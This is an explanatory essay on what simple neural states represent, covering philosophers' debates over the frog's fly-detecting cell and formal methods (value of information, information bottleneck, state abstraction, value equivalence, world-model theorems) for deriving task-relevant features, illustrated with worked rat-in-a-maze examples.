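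Shea can't choose between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", which explain the frog's success equally well. It is also unclear whether "fly" should cover only one order of insects or include other flying invertebrates. He settles on "flyish", which he thinks is about as precise as such a simple system allows. The firing may have several closely related contents, or a single one that no English word fits exactly. Either way, there is no clear answer to whether firing at the moth in the first table is an error.

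Shea qualifies this result in the reply that mentions the scales. He notes that real animals usually use such an early visual signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing" over "fly there". "Fly there" is the answer for the philosophers' frog, in which one cell leads directly to one kind of behaviour.

### Why counting gives a clearer answer

Humans and other animals can tell roughly which of two collections has more members without counting them. Psychologists explain this by positing an internal quantity, called an analogue magnitude, that grows with the number of items. This quantity would also correlate with the total area the items cover and the total amount of material.

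Shea argues that such a state has a more determinate content than the frog's cell, because learning has stabilised its use in a wider range of situations. Suppose an animal learns to choose the larger of two piles of identical berries. The pile with more berries also covers more area, so either number or area could explain the animal's success. Now suppose the same state also guides choices between a few big items and many small ones, and between sequences of sounds, and that the animal keeps being rewarded for choosing the more numerous set. Area doesn't explain its success with items of different sizes, and sounds have no area, but the state's correlation with number explains its success in every case.

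The argument depends on what the animal has learned. In laboratory studies, the experimenter makes the reward depend on number, so it is clear what the animal has learned. Shea finds it only plausible that some natural situations work the same way. He also allows that a simpler animal might have a similar mechanism that evolved just for following the larger of two shoals of fish. Its state might then represent the number of fellow fish rather than number in general. The two mechanisms could work the same way from moment to moment but represent different things because of their histories.

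Bergman makes a similar point about learning. Suppose a frog finds air-gun pellets unpleasant to swallow and stops striking at small dark things that follow the pop of the gun. If its cell represented "small dark moving thing", the frog would have learned to miss things it ought to detect, even though it now feeds itself better. It seems more natural to say that the cell represented flies, or edible things, all along and that the frog has become better at recognising them. Bergman acknowledges that the content itself might instead change as the frog learns.

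### What the frog needs and what it can detect

Other philosophers pick different points in the series from small dark things to survival. Ruth Millikan starts from the systems that respond to the cell. They do what they evolved to do only when the tongue brings in something to eat, whether or not it is black. "So the firing means frog food," she writes in a passage that Martínez quotes.

Neander objects that this approach makes contents far too specific. Male hoverflies chase passing females, and a chase leads to offspring only when the female is fertile and lives long enough to lay eggs. If the male's internal state represents whatever a chase needs to produce offspring, then it represents a fertile female that will live long enough to lay eggs, and the male misrepresents his target whenever he chases an infertile one.

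Millikan answers that a state can represent only what it carries information about, and that the male hoverfly has no information about fertility. Martínez shows that the male does have such information in the ordinary statistical sense. Suppose 10% of the things that fly past are female hoverflies, and 80% of those are fertile. A passing object then has an 8% chance of being a fertile female. Suppose also that half of the things that set off the male's detector are females. Even though the detector responds to fertile and infertile females in exactly the same way, the chance rises to 40% when it fires, so it carries information about fertile females.

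Neander proposes that simple states represent the perceptible features an animal can tell apart. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its eye and tongue are working as they evolved to work, so she finds it odd to say that the frog made a mistake. On her view, its state correctly represents a small dark moving thing. Critics reply that the same reasoning implies that the state represents the pattern of light on the frog's retina, since that pattern is an even closer cause of the cell's firing, and hardly anyone wants to say that the frog represents its own retina. Neander has proposed an additional principle to prevent this, though Bergman cites several philosophers who think it fails.

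Shea objects to her view for a different reason. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving objects that aren't prey, and begins to starve. If its states represent only small dark moving objects, they are all correct, and misrepresentation can't explain why the toad is doing so badly. He thinks Neander is answering a different question, the one scientists who study toads ask, which is how toads detect prey. Answering that requires a description of the features they respond to. But one can ask how well a toad detects prey only if what it represents differs from the signs it relies on.

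The two approaches give very different results for Paul Pietroski's imaginary animals, the "kimus". Kimus are drawn to the red of the setting sun, so they climb hills at dusk. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has ever met these predators. Pietroski finds it absurd to say that the state drawing kimus uphill represents safety from predators. Shea accepts that it does in sufficiently simple kimus. He suspects that we resist this because we picture animals that consciously see red, and he thinks intuitions about such cases deserve little weight anyway.

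### Living with several contents, or choosing one

Bergman suspects that there is no single right answer, and argues that this best explains why specialists have such different intuitions about the frog. We can use the word "bald" without knowing exactly how little hair it takes, and it still clearly doesn't apply to someone with a full head of hair. What the frog's state represents might similarly be indeterminate within limits. The candidates range from small dark things to food, and nobody proposes distant helicopters. Bergman suggests treating the state as having several contents at once, some of which make better sense of the frog's behaviour while others fit better with what the frog can discriminate.

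The disagreement is weaker evidence than Bergman suggests, because people would also disagree if they had different explanations in mind, each requiring one definite content. Accepting several contents is an attractive way to end the dispute, but it doesn't tell an analyst whether to record the strike at the pellet as an error.

Artiga objects that a theory that allows many contents for a dragonfly's neurons will probably also allow many for the simple states in human brains, where cognitive scientists seem to assume definite contents. A theory that gave a single plausible content would at least be preferable. He and Martínez both try to build such a theory by asking how the candidate contents are related.

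Martínez notes that the frog's way of feeding could evolve only because properties the frog can detect, such as being small and dark, kept occurring together with useful ones, such as being nutritious. They keep occurring together because small, dark, nutritious insects produce offspring like themselves. Some philosophers of science define natural kinds as clusters of properties that an underlying mechanism holds together, and Martínez proposes that the content is the smallest such kind that includes all the candidates. This is the kind *peach* for his imaginary creature, and would presumably be a kind of fly for the frog.

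Artiga worries that the patterns of light on an animal's retina, which also correlate with success, might end up in the cluster and produce a kind for which we have no name. He also worries that animals may represent things that don't form such clusters, perhaps including the colour red. In his alternative, the analyst first lists the properties that explain why the systems responding to the signal succeeded, which removes the light patterns. The content is then whichever of these properties best explains why the others occur together. Being a mosquito helps to explain why an insect is small and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it is a mosquito. So, assuming for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the dragonfly's neurons represent mosquitoes.

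Shea rejects both approaches, along with an earlier one of the same type, because the property that ties the others together may not be the one that matters for success. He imagines a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the plants' look, smell and usual location. The plant explains why these signs occur together, but the frog needs only water, and spawning in a pool somewhere else wouldn't be a failure. The example is a serious problem for Martínez. Artiga has a possible answer, since his first step keeps only properties that explain success, and being a pitcher plant may not be one of them. But then his first step plays the role that Shea gives to task functions.

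### Is the task only in the analyst's eye?

Egan takes the same view of the frog as of the face area, and thinks that facts about the animal will never settle what its internal state represents. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she accepts that internal states are real, that they correlate with things outside, and that the brain performs computations on them. She regards their contents as a gloss that scientists add to make the computations easier to understand. A scientist will probably choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment, but might prefer "small dark moving thing" to explain how its visual system works. Evidence still limits the choice, since nobody could defend the claim that the frog's neurons represent something unrelated to their activity.

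According to Shea, Egan applies this diagnosis to his own theory in her review of his book. Many objective causal relations connect an animal's states to its surroundings. Shea selects the ones that give an unmediated explanation of success, and Egan argues that this preference reflects what human explainers find illuminating.

Shea answers with the example of a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze and takes an efficient route to food. The firing of one of its place cells correlates with the rat's being at that place, with there being a small black dot on the floor, and with a particular arrangement of visible landmarks. The food reinforces the whole pattern of computation and behaviour because the rat was at that place, from which this direction leads to food. The dot and the landmarks did not contribute in this way. He holds that these are facts about causes and don't depend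 on who is explaining them. A direct explanation may also be easier to follow, but that isn't what makes it direct, just as longer texts are often harder to explain even though a text's length depends on its word count.

Egan also argues that contents are unnecessary, because the correlations already explain how the animal succeeds. Shea replies that correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but that explaining why the outcome counts as a success requires the history that made it a task function.

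The reply succeeds once an analyst has decided to explain how the rat came to have a successful routine. But the analyst must first choose between explaining that and explaining how the rat recognises where it is. Shea grants something close to this. In the book he allows that our interests may affect whether we use this kind of explanation at all, and in the 2021 reply he calls it "a question for the theorist" which behaviours count as successes. He proposes that task functions are the best general answer in many central cases. In Egan's example, a scientist studying the frog's visual system can accept everything Shea says about evolution and still find it useful to describe the frog's state as representing a "small dark moving thing".

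### Whose task it is

We also have to choose which system is performing the task. Neander's remark that nothing has gone wrong with the frog when it strikes at a pellet is most persuasive if we consider only the eye, because the cell responded as it normally does even though the frog got no food.

Theories like Millikan's deal with this by identifying what she calls the representation's *consumer*, the later system that the state guides. But there may be several consumers. The muscles that move the frog's tongue can do their part if something is within reach at the right spot, whereas the stomach needs something digestible. David Papineau suggests looking at what the consumer achieves without help from other systems. In the frog's case, he takes this to be catching flying insects. Bergman doubts that this narrows down the task enough. The frog has no other system that makes sure its prey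 isn't poisonous, so it is unclear why the consumer's own job isn't to catch non-poisonous flying insects.

Shea assigns tasks to the whole organism and doesn't require a special consumer. A state can therefore be wrong even when every part of the animal is working properly, because the animal can still fail in an unusual environment. Parts can differ in content, because each gets its content from what it contributes to the task. Shea describes a neural network that learns to sort objects into two boxes. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, its middle units to individual objects it has encountered before, and its output units to the two categories. All of them contribute to the single task of sorting, but saying that they all represent the category would leave out how the network sorts the objects.

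The whole system can be a group of animals. A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance that directs other bees to it, and Shea describes sending them there as a task function of the colony. A single animal can also have more than one task. Some male spiders approach females that will eat them during or after mating. Evolution explains the approach, which doesn't help the male survive, while other processes in his body have the task of keeping him alive for now. To say what a state in the spider represents, an analyst has to know which of these tasks it serves.

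People can also give an animal a new task. Shea imagines using a glow worm as a light-sensitive switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark. Warming the room is then a task function of the arrangement, because somebody designed the arrangement to do that, but this function doesn't help explain why glow worms glow.

Merely observing an animal doesn't have this effect. Suppose a researcher records from the frog's eye and uses the firing to count pellets as they swing past. A decoder may count them very accurately, which is useful for the researcher's task. But counting pellets has never helped a frog to survive or taught it anything, and nobody designed the frog to do it. On Shea's account, the frog's task is still to catch flies.

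## Working out which features a task makes relevant

If a frog's task is to catch flies, a fly's position could obviously help it, and the colour of the fly's wings probably couldn't. Many other features of the frog's surroundings are harder to judge by intuition. Decision theory and computer science offer several ways to derive the relevant features from a description of the task.

### What a feature is worth

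The *value of information* of a feature is the expected payoff of the best choice made knowing the feature, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without knowing it. According to *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems*, this is the typical measure for a risk-neutral decision maker, who cares only about the average payoff.

Suppose a rat can get food by walking down a corridor or climbing a wall. The corridor yields 2 units, measured as food minus effort. Climbing yields 10 if the wall is rough, because the rat gets over it and finds more food, and −4 if the wall is smooth, because the rat falls off. Half of the walls are rough. A rat that can't tell rough walls from smooth ones can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 from climbing, so it should climb every time. A rat that knows the texture can climb the rough walls for 10 and take the corridor for 2 when the wall is smooth,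 which averages 6. Knowing the texture therefore adds 6 − 3 = 3 units on average.

Now suppose the experimenter puts a lid on the maze so that the rat can't climb. The rat gets 2 units from the corridor whether or not it knows the texture, so knowing the texture is worth 0. The goal is still food and the walls are the same. Only the available actions have changed, which is why a task description has to include them.

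Even if a feature affects the reward, learning it has value only when it could change what the rat does. If the corridor gave a reward of 12, the rat should take it regardless of the wall's texture. If climbing a smooth wall gave a reward of 3, the rat should always climb.

The same calculation works for an internal state that tracks a feature imperfectly. Suppose a signal in the rat's brain is right about the texture 74% of the time, which corresponds to roughly 0.17 bits. When the signal indicates a rough wall, climbing yields 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 4 = 6.36 on average. When it indicates a smooth wall, climbing yields −0.36, so the rat should take the corridor. The overall average is 4.18, which makes the signal worth 1.18 units. If the signal were right only 55% of the time, climbing would yield 2.3 even when the signal indicated a smooth wall, which is still better than the corridor. The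 rat should then climb every time, as it would without the signal, so the signal would be worth nothing even though it carries some information about a relevant feature.

The rat should climb whenever the probability that the wall is rough exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. For this choice, it only needs to know which side of 3/7 the probability is on. If the corridor's payoff changed from day to day, the threshold would change too, and the rat would do better to track the probability itself. Baker and colleagues mention theories on which it is most useful to represent a probability distribution over the possibilities, and doing so would help in this case.

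Whether a feature is relevant also depends on how payoff is measured. Suppose the rat will starve unless it gets at least 5 units of food tonight. The corridor can't provide that much, so the rat should climb whatever the texture, and knowing the texture doesn't improve its chance of survival. If payoff is measured in average food instead, knowing the texture is still worth 3 units.

Valuing features one at a time is also risky. Suppose food is behind the left door when a light and a tone are both on or both off, and behind the right door otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the light nor the tone alone helps the rat choose a door, but together they locate the food every time. Now suppose that rough walls, and only rough walls, smell of pine. Texture and smell are then each worth 3 units, but a rat that knows one gains nothing from the other. An analyst who tested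 each feature separately would leave the light and the tone off the list and count the wall's 3 units twice.

### Keeping enough and no more

Information theory avoids this problem by assessing the internal state as a whole. A state is *sufficient* for a task if it retains all the information in the input that bears on the task. It is *minimal* if it also retains as little else as possible. Write X for the input, Y for whatever matters to the task, and r for the internal state. Then r is sufficient when

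I(r;Y) = I(X;Y)

and a minimal sufficient state is one that meets this condition with the smallest possible I(r;X).

Suppose each wall is rough or smooth, black or white, and warm or cold, with all eight combinations equally likely. The input then contains three bits. Let Y be whether the rat can climb the wall, which depends only on texture. A state that copies the whole input carries three bits about the input and one bit about Y, so it is sufficient but not minimal. A state that records only texture carries one bit about the input and one bit about Y, so it is both sufficient and minimal. A state that records only colour carries one bit about the input and none about Y.

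In the example with the light and the tone, the minimal sufficient state records whether the two match, a feature an analyst might not have thought to list. When rough walls always smell of pine, a state that records either the roughness or the smell is sufficient and minimal. The mathematics can't determine which one the state represents, just as it couldn't distinguish having a heart from having a kidney.

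*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) turned these ideas into a procedure. Claude Shannon's original theory of information dealt with transmitting messages and deliberately left out whether their content mattered to anyone. The 1999 paper defines the relevant information in a signal as the information the signal provides about a second variable. In the same recording of speech, the words are relevant if the second variable is a transcript, and the sound of the voice is relevant if it is the speaker's identity.

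Rate distortion theory, an older method, required users to say in advance how bad each possible distortion of the signal would be. Tishby and colleagues objected that people seldom know this, and that an arbitrary answer would select features arbitrarily. Their method needs only examples of the signal paired with the second variable. Someone still has to choose that variable, and an analyst of brains or networks can use the task description to do so.

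The procedure looks for the internal state that minimises

I(r;X) − β I(r;Y)

The first term is the amount of information the state retains about the input, which raises the total to be minimised. The second is the amount it retains about the relevant variable, Y, and β sets how many bits about the input each bit about Y can offset. At β = 0, the best solution gives every input the same internal state. As β rises, the solution can retain more detail. In the walls example, recording texture adds one bit to the first term and provides one bit about Y, so it lowers the total whenever β is above 1. If another feature also adds one bit to the first term but provides only a tenth of a bit about Y, and the state must either record it fully or leave it out, recording it lowers the total only when β is above 10. The number of features worth recording can therefore grow while the task stays the same.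 Wall colour adds nothing about Y, so no value of β justifies recording it.

The optimal solution groups inputs by what they predict about Y. A black rough wall and a white rough wall predict the same thing, so they can share an internal state. This similarity follows from the objective, so the analyst doesn't have to specify which inputs are alike.

However, the method counts bits without measuring how they affect payoffs. If the corridor's payoff were 12, a state that recorded texture would still be sufficient and minimal for predicting whether the rat could climb the wall, but the rat would have no use for that information. The analyst could instead let Y be the best action, but this leaves out things that some systems need.

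### Five ways to merge situations

Most tasks involve a series of choices. Computer scientists model such tasks as *Markov decision processes*, which specify the possible situations, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards. They call the situations "states", but "situations" avoids confusion with the system's internal states. The *value* of an action is the total reward the system can expect if it takes that action now and makes the best choices afterwards.

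*State abstraction* means merging situations that a system can treat alike. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a wide hallway whose exit is at the far end. An agent needs to know how far along the hallway it is, but its position from side to side makes no difference to the best action or the expected reward. The squares in each row across the hallway can therefore be merged into one.

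The thesis summarises a 2006 paper by Li, Walsh and Littman that compared five rules for merging situations, which differ in what the merged situations must have in common. To see how the choice of rule affects a list of features, suppose the rat knows about three more details of its maze. The food beyond a rough wall may be worth 10 or 12 units. It may be in one pile or in two equal piles, which the rat eats one after the other. The floor may be sawdust, where a fall costs 4 units, or concrete, where it costs 6. Four of the rules give the following lists.

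| What merged situations must share | Features that the rat must track |
|---|---|
| The best action | Texture |
| The best action and its value | Texture, amount of food |
| The value of every action | Texture, amount of food, type of floor |
| The rewards and dynamics at each step | Texture, amount of food, type of floor, number of piles |

The amount of food changes the value of climbing but not whether the rat should climb. The floor affects only the value of climbing a smooth wall, which the rat shouldn't do anyway. The number of piles doesn't affect any action's total value, but it affects when the rat receives the food. The remaining rule allows situations to be merged only if every action has the same value in each of them, however well or badly the rat behaves. The number of piles matters for this rule too, because a rat that always left after one pile would miss half the food if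 there were two. Li and colleagues proved that the rules form a series in which looser rules permit any merger that a stricter rule permits.

The shortest list of features seems to fit the definition of task-relevance best, since a rat that tracks texture alone can choose correctly between the wall and the corridor. But planning with situations merged by best action alone can provably lead a system to behave badly, while the other four merging rules always preserve the best behaviour.

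An example with two feeding places shows the reason. The far one has 10 units of food, and the trip there uses up 2. The near one has 1 unit, and the trip uses up 1. The rat should go to the far place, for a net gain of 8 instead of 0. At either place, though, the best action is to eat, so the loosest rule merges them. If the merged place counts as having the average amount of food, 5.5 units, the net gain seems to be 4.5 for the near place and only 3.5 for the far one. A rat that plans with this model will wrongly choose the near place. A rat that already has the habit of going to the far place can do well without distinguishing the two once it arrives.

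Walsh, Li and Littman work through a small example by computer in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An agent moves around a grid, and each situation has four features: X and Y coordinates, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. When situations could be merged only if the value of every action matched, the relevant features were colour, Y and X. When only the best action and its value had to match, colour was no longer relevant, because it affects the penalty for an action that the agent has no reason to take. When only the best action had to match, X was the only relevant feature, and planning with X alone gave worse behaviour. The counter was not relevant in any of the three cases.

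An analyst who has specified the task may still get several lists of relevant features. The right list depends on whether the system is carrying out a routine it has already mastered or working out what to do. The analyst can often choose between them by describing the task more precisely. For example, "going to the far feeding place" and "finding out which feeding place is better" are different tasks.

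### Predicting observations as well as acting

None of these rules would make the rat track wall colour. Suppose the colour determines which of two lamps lights up after the rat eats, and the lamps have no other effect. Colour is then irrelevant to getting food, but a rat that had to predict what it would see next would need to know the colour.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) compares what the internal states of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from rewards, must contain for different purposes. A state may contain enough information to determine the value of each action. It takes more to predict the reward and the system's own next internal state, and more still to predict the next observation. The paper shows that a state that meets a more demanding requirement also meets the easier ones, but not necessarily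 the reverse. The rat could predict its own next internal state without knowing about the lamps, provided that its internal states don't register them.

An internal state that never changed would predict the next state perfectly, so researchers combine this kind of prediction with another requirement. Ni and colleagues prove that if a state predicts its successor and gives the correct action values, it must also contain the expected reward. For example, if later rewards count as much as immediate ones, and the rat can expect 10 units before eating the first pile and 5 afterwards, the first pile must provide 5.

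*Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity* (Berger and Machens, 2020) applies a similar distinction to animals. A *habitual agent* has already settled on the best way to behave and keeps only the information it needs to behave that way. A *model-based agent* keeps all the information that helps predict future observations, including some that doesn't matter now but might later.

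The habitual agent's needs were derived for an experiment in which mice heard a high or low tone, waited for a signal, and then licked one of two spouts depending on the tone. The length of the wait was fixed in one version and random in the other. The agent had to remember the tone in both. When the wait was fixed, it also had to track elapsed time so that it could start preparing to lick before the signal. When the wait was random, it couldn't do this, so it could merge every moment of the wait into one internal state for each tone.

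Recordings from a motor area of the mouse brain fit this pattern, with activity changing during the fixed wait and staying steady during the random one. But the result depends on Berger and Machens's assumptions about the task, including that the mice try to lick as early as possible and that licking takes several preparatory movements. The ideal agent also switched sharply from one internal state to the next, whereas the real neurons' activity rose or fell gradually. Berger and Machens suggest that a rougher, less demanding record of time may be good enough, since licking slightly sooner gains the mouse very little.

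*Efficient task representations for habitual and model-based behaviour* (Berger, 2022), a later conference abstract, compares the two kinds of agent on a classic working-memory task. It reports that both reproduced the main features of activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory, but only the model-based agent closely reproduced the activity that persisted during the delay. This could mean that the animals retained more than they needed to choose correctly, although a good match to the recordings doesn't prove that the brain has the same goal as the model.

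The abstract describes the model-based agent's goal as predicting all *ethologically relevant* observations, meaning those that matter in the animal's natural life. Without some such restriction, the animal would have to track every predictable detail of its surroundings, and the criterion would rule out almost nothing. But the restriction means the analyst again has to judge which observations matter. Adding prediction to the task can therefore make many more features relevant without making it any easier to decide what the task is.

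### Starting from the goal

State abstraction starts with a complete description of the possible situations and then merges some of them. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) think this order is wrong for animals and people, who have no such description to start from. On a busy road, someone trying to cross needs to know where the crossing is and whether the light is green, while someone trying to hail a taxi needs to know which approaching vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. On this view, the goal determines how each person divides up the scene from the start.

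Their formal proposal starts with *experiences*, which are sequences of observations and actions. Each way an agent can behave gives a probability distribution over experiences, and a goal ranks these distributions from better to worse. Distributions that the goal ranks equally belong to the same *telic state* (from the Greek word for an end or purpose). If you want to walk to the park and don't care how, all six routes in their example form one telic state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't.

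Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, used an earlier version of the idea to infer goals from behaviour. Rats sniffed an odour that indicated whether a drink was available on the left, the right or both sides. One side gave a larger drink or gave it sooner, and this changed from time to time without warning. The researchers assumed that each rat's goal was a weighted combination of three preferences: for large drinks over small ones, short delays over long ones, and the right side over the left. They found the weights that best fitted each rat's choices. The weights for size and delay were significantly larger than those for simulated rats that chose at random, but the weight for side was not. This suggests that size and delay mattered to the rats and that side itself did not. The method couldn't have revealed a preference for any feature that the researchers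 hadn't included.

The proposal makes the dependence on goals very clear, but telic states specify which outcomes an agent can regard as equally good, while an analyst usually wants to know what the agent has to detect to bring those outcomes about. All six routes to the park are equivalent, yet someone walking along one of them still needs to know where to turn. Similarly, a rat that wants 10 units of food can be indifferent between getting them over a rough wall and getting them some other way. The wall's texture then doesn't affect how good the outcome is, though knowing it may be worth 3 units in reaching the food.

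Amir and his co-authors allow for this by letting an agent's actions depend on its whole past experience as well as on its goal. They also acknowledge that their approach takes the set of possible observations and actions for granted, so part of the problem shifts to specifying that set. An analyst can use telic states to make the goal precise, and then use value of information or state abstraction to find which features help achieve it.

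### What an ideal system needs and what a real one has

All of these methods identify what a system would need to perform a task as well as possible, which may differ from what any particular system contains. The rat in the first example would benefit from knowing the texture of the wall, but it may never have learned to tell rough walls from smooth ones. It may rely on the smell of pine instead, and do just as well as long as the smell and the texture occur together. Or its neurons may carry information about texture even when the lid is on the maze and the information is useless.

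Real systems also probably represent more features than the minimal list contains. Abel's *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* reports a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compact state abstraction is NP-hard, so probably no method can do it quickly in every case. A brain that evolved or learned under time pressure is therefore likely to keep some distinctions it doesn't need.

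The system's performance gives us some evidence. If the rat can only climb or take the corridor, it can't average more than 3 units over many trials unless its choices vary with texture or something correlated with it. A rat that averages close to 6 must therefore be getting that information from somewhere. But the information might come from its whiskers as it touches the wall, while the experimenter is recording from the hippocampus.

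## Describing the task more widely: navigation, food-finding, survival

A rat running through a maze is also looking for food and staying alive. Baker and colleagues suggest that navigating the maze could be a special case of finding food, which could be a special case of surviving. Describing the task as food-finding instead of navigation can make wall texture relevant, as in the climbing example.

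Widening the task from navigation to finding food changes the actions available to the rat as well as its goal. "Getting through the maze" assumes that the rat stays in the corridors, while "finding food" lets it leave them. Texture becomes relevant because the rat can leave, which is why putting a lid on the maze made texture worthless. Widening the task again to survival means the rat must also drink, keep warm and avoid predators, in all the places and seasons it lives through, and the time span grows from minutes to a lifetime.

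### Adding tasks and adding alternatives

A task description can become wider in two senses, which have different effects on the list of relevant features.

In one sense, the new description is a collection of tasks that includes the old one, and the system has to do well at all of them. Amir and colleagues mention a rat that prefers routes to food when it is hungry and routes to water when it is thirsty. Suppose the food and the water are each equally likely to be in any of a maze's four arms, independently of each other. A rat that only looks for food needs two bits of information about the maze, while a rat that looks for both needs four. The second rat also has to keep track of whether it is hungry or thirsty, which neither task required on its own.

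Widening a task in this sense can't shorten the list of distinctions an internal state must keep, because a state that is good enough for every task in the larger collection is also good enough for every task in the smaller one. But the list may stay the same. If the water were always next to the food, two bits about the maze would still be enough.

In the other sense, the old task is one means to a broader goal, and the system can abandon it for a better means. Features that were relevant to the old task can then become irrelevant. In the climbing example, neither the corridor nor the wall ever yielded more than 10 units, and knowing the texture was worth 3 units on average. Now suppose that food on the ground outside the maze always yields 12 units, and that the rat has time for only one of the three options. It should eat the food on the ground whatever the wall is like, so knowing the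 texture is worth nothing again, and so is knowing the way through the maze.

| What the rat can do | Value of knowing the texture |
|---|---|
| Take the corridor | 0 |
| Take the corridor or climb | 3 |
| Take the corridor, climb, or eat food that is always on the ground | 0 |
| The same, but the food is on the ground only half the time, and the rat can see whether it is there | 1.5 |

In the last row, texture is worth nothing when there is food on the ground and 3 units when there isn't. The presence of food on the ground has also become relevant.

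We can often tell the two senses apart by whether the analyst would join the parts of the description with "and" or "or". *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a maintenance robot that must either fix a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If there is always an engineer next door, the robot can do its job without knowing anything about the inside of the machine. But if engineers are hard to find and some repairs are difficult, the robot has to compare its chances of fixing the machine with its chances of finding an engineer, so it needs information about both. An alternative reduces the information the robot needs only if it is reliable enough to make this comparison unnecessary.

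Describing a rat's task as survival rather than food-finding adds relevant features, such as the location of water, because the rat has to drink and avoid predators as well as eat. It may also remove details about any particular source of food, because the rat can eat many different things in many places.

The rule that a collection of tasks can only lengthen the list also assumes that the system can store everything on it. Suppose a rat can store only one bit about each wall. It spends one day in ten on the climbing task, where texture is worth 3 units, and the other nine on a new task, where wall colour is worth 3 units. Storing texture gains it an average of 0.3 units a day, and storing colour gains it 2.7. The rat should store colour and get worse at climbing, even though texture is still relevant to one of its tasks.

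### Which models of the world are good enough

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse how the demands on a system grow as it has to plan for more purposes. A system that plans has a *model* of its environment, which predicts the reward for each action and the probabilities of the situations that may follow. It also has one or more *policies*, which are rules for choosing actions, and *value functions*, which assign a number to each situation according to how good it is to be there. Many planning methods repeatedly apply a calculation called the Bellman update:

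new value of a situation = expected (reward + γ × value of the next situation)

The policy determines the action and the model predicts what follows. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and value functions if they give the same updates for all of them. If the system uses only those policies and value functions, it makes no difference which of the two models it has.

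For example, suppose a rat that jumps off a wall lands in place A with probability 0.5, in B with probability 0.3 and in C with probability 0.2. There are 10 units of food in A, 10 in B and none in C, so jumping yields 8 units of food on average. A model with probabilities of 0.8 for A, 0 for B and 0.2 for C would give the same average, so a rat that only cares about food doesn't need to distinguish A from B. Suppose the rat sometimes needs water too, and there are 6 units of it in A and none elsewhere. The correct average is 3 units of water, but the inaccurate model predicts 4.8. Only the true probabilities give the right averages for both food and water.

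Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions never enlarges the set of acceptable models. They also show how fast the set shrinks when there are finitely many situations and actions and the rewards are known. With 20 situations and 5 actions, a model contains 1,900 probabilities that can vary independently. If the model has to support m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different value functions, the number that can still vary is at most 20 × (100 − mk). With five policies, ten value functions lower this limit to 1,000, and twenty lower it to zero, which leaves only the true model.

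Adding a task rules out more models only if it is sufficiently different from the tasks already included. If the rat's next task is to maximise the total of food and water, adding that value function rules out no more models, because a model that gives the right averages for food and water also gives the right average for their sum. A task description can therefore cover many more goals without requiring the system to know anything more. But a fairly small set of goals can require a complete model if the goals are varied enough.

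The true model is always among the acceptable ones, so the analysis can't show that a system lacks information it doesn't need. But a system with limited capacity may have a good reason to leave such information out. In simulated tasks such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart, Grimm and colleagues compared models fitted to support planning with models fitted to predict every change of situation. The models fitted for planning led to better performance, especially when they had to be very simple.

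### What competence at many goals requires

Grimm and colleagues derive what a model must get right from what it is used for. Richens and colleagues reason from an agent's behaviour, and prove that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built or trained.

Their theorem applies to an environment with finitely many situations, each of which the agent can reach from any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what follows each action don't change over time. The agent observes its full situation. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one place and then another, or choices between such sequences. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

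The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible outcomes. For example, suppose a rat will try to climb a wall 100 times. Before it starts, it bets on whether it will succeed more than 20 times, and it gets a reward if it is right. The experimenter repeats the offer with 21, 22 and so on. If a competent rat changes its bet at around 30, it probably succeeds in about 30% of its attempts. Anyone who knows how the rat bets can work out this probability, so the way it chooses must contain that information.

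In general, if P is the true probability that an action leads to a given situation, an analyst can use the agent's choices to estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the agent has at least half the best possible chance of success for goals with up to 101 sub-goals. The error is then at most 0.1 for something that happens half the time, and at most about 0.02 for something that happens 1% of the time. That second bound is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the standard without having learned that the event ever happens. The agent has to learn more about rare events as the maximum number of sub-goals (n) grows or its allowed shortfall from the best possible chance of success (δ) shrinks.

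The number of steps a goal takes matters as well as the variety of goals. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be achieved by their next action. Even if such an agent always chooses optimally, nobody can work out the environment's probabilities from its choices, so the agent doesn't need a predictive model. For example, if a rat always presses the better of two levers, we learn which lever works more often, but not whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

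In an experiment with 20 situations and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents on varying amounts of experience and then extracted a model from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's standard. The extracted models were still fairly accurate, and their average error roughly halved when the number of sub-goals an agent could handle quadrupled. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent only partly observes, and shows that choices between two sub-goals are enough.

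These theorems don't imply that a rat with many goals must represent everything around it. The first assumes that the agent can observe its full situation, and concerns only how situations change. The analyst also decides what counts as a situation. If the description includes wall colour, some of the goals involve reaching a wall of a particular colour, so the agent has to learn how the colour changes. An analyst who thinks the rat has no such goals can leave colour out, and the theorem then doesn't require the rat to know about it. Richens and colleagues also note that the result doesn't show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan.

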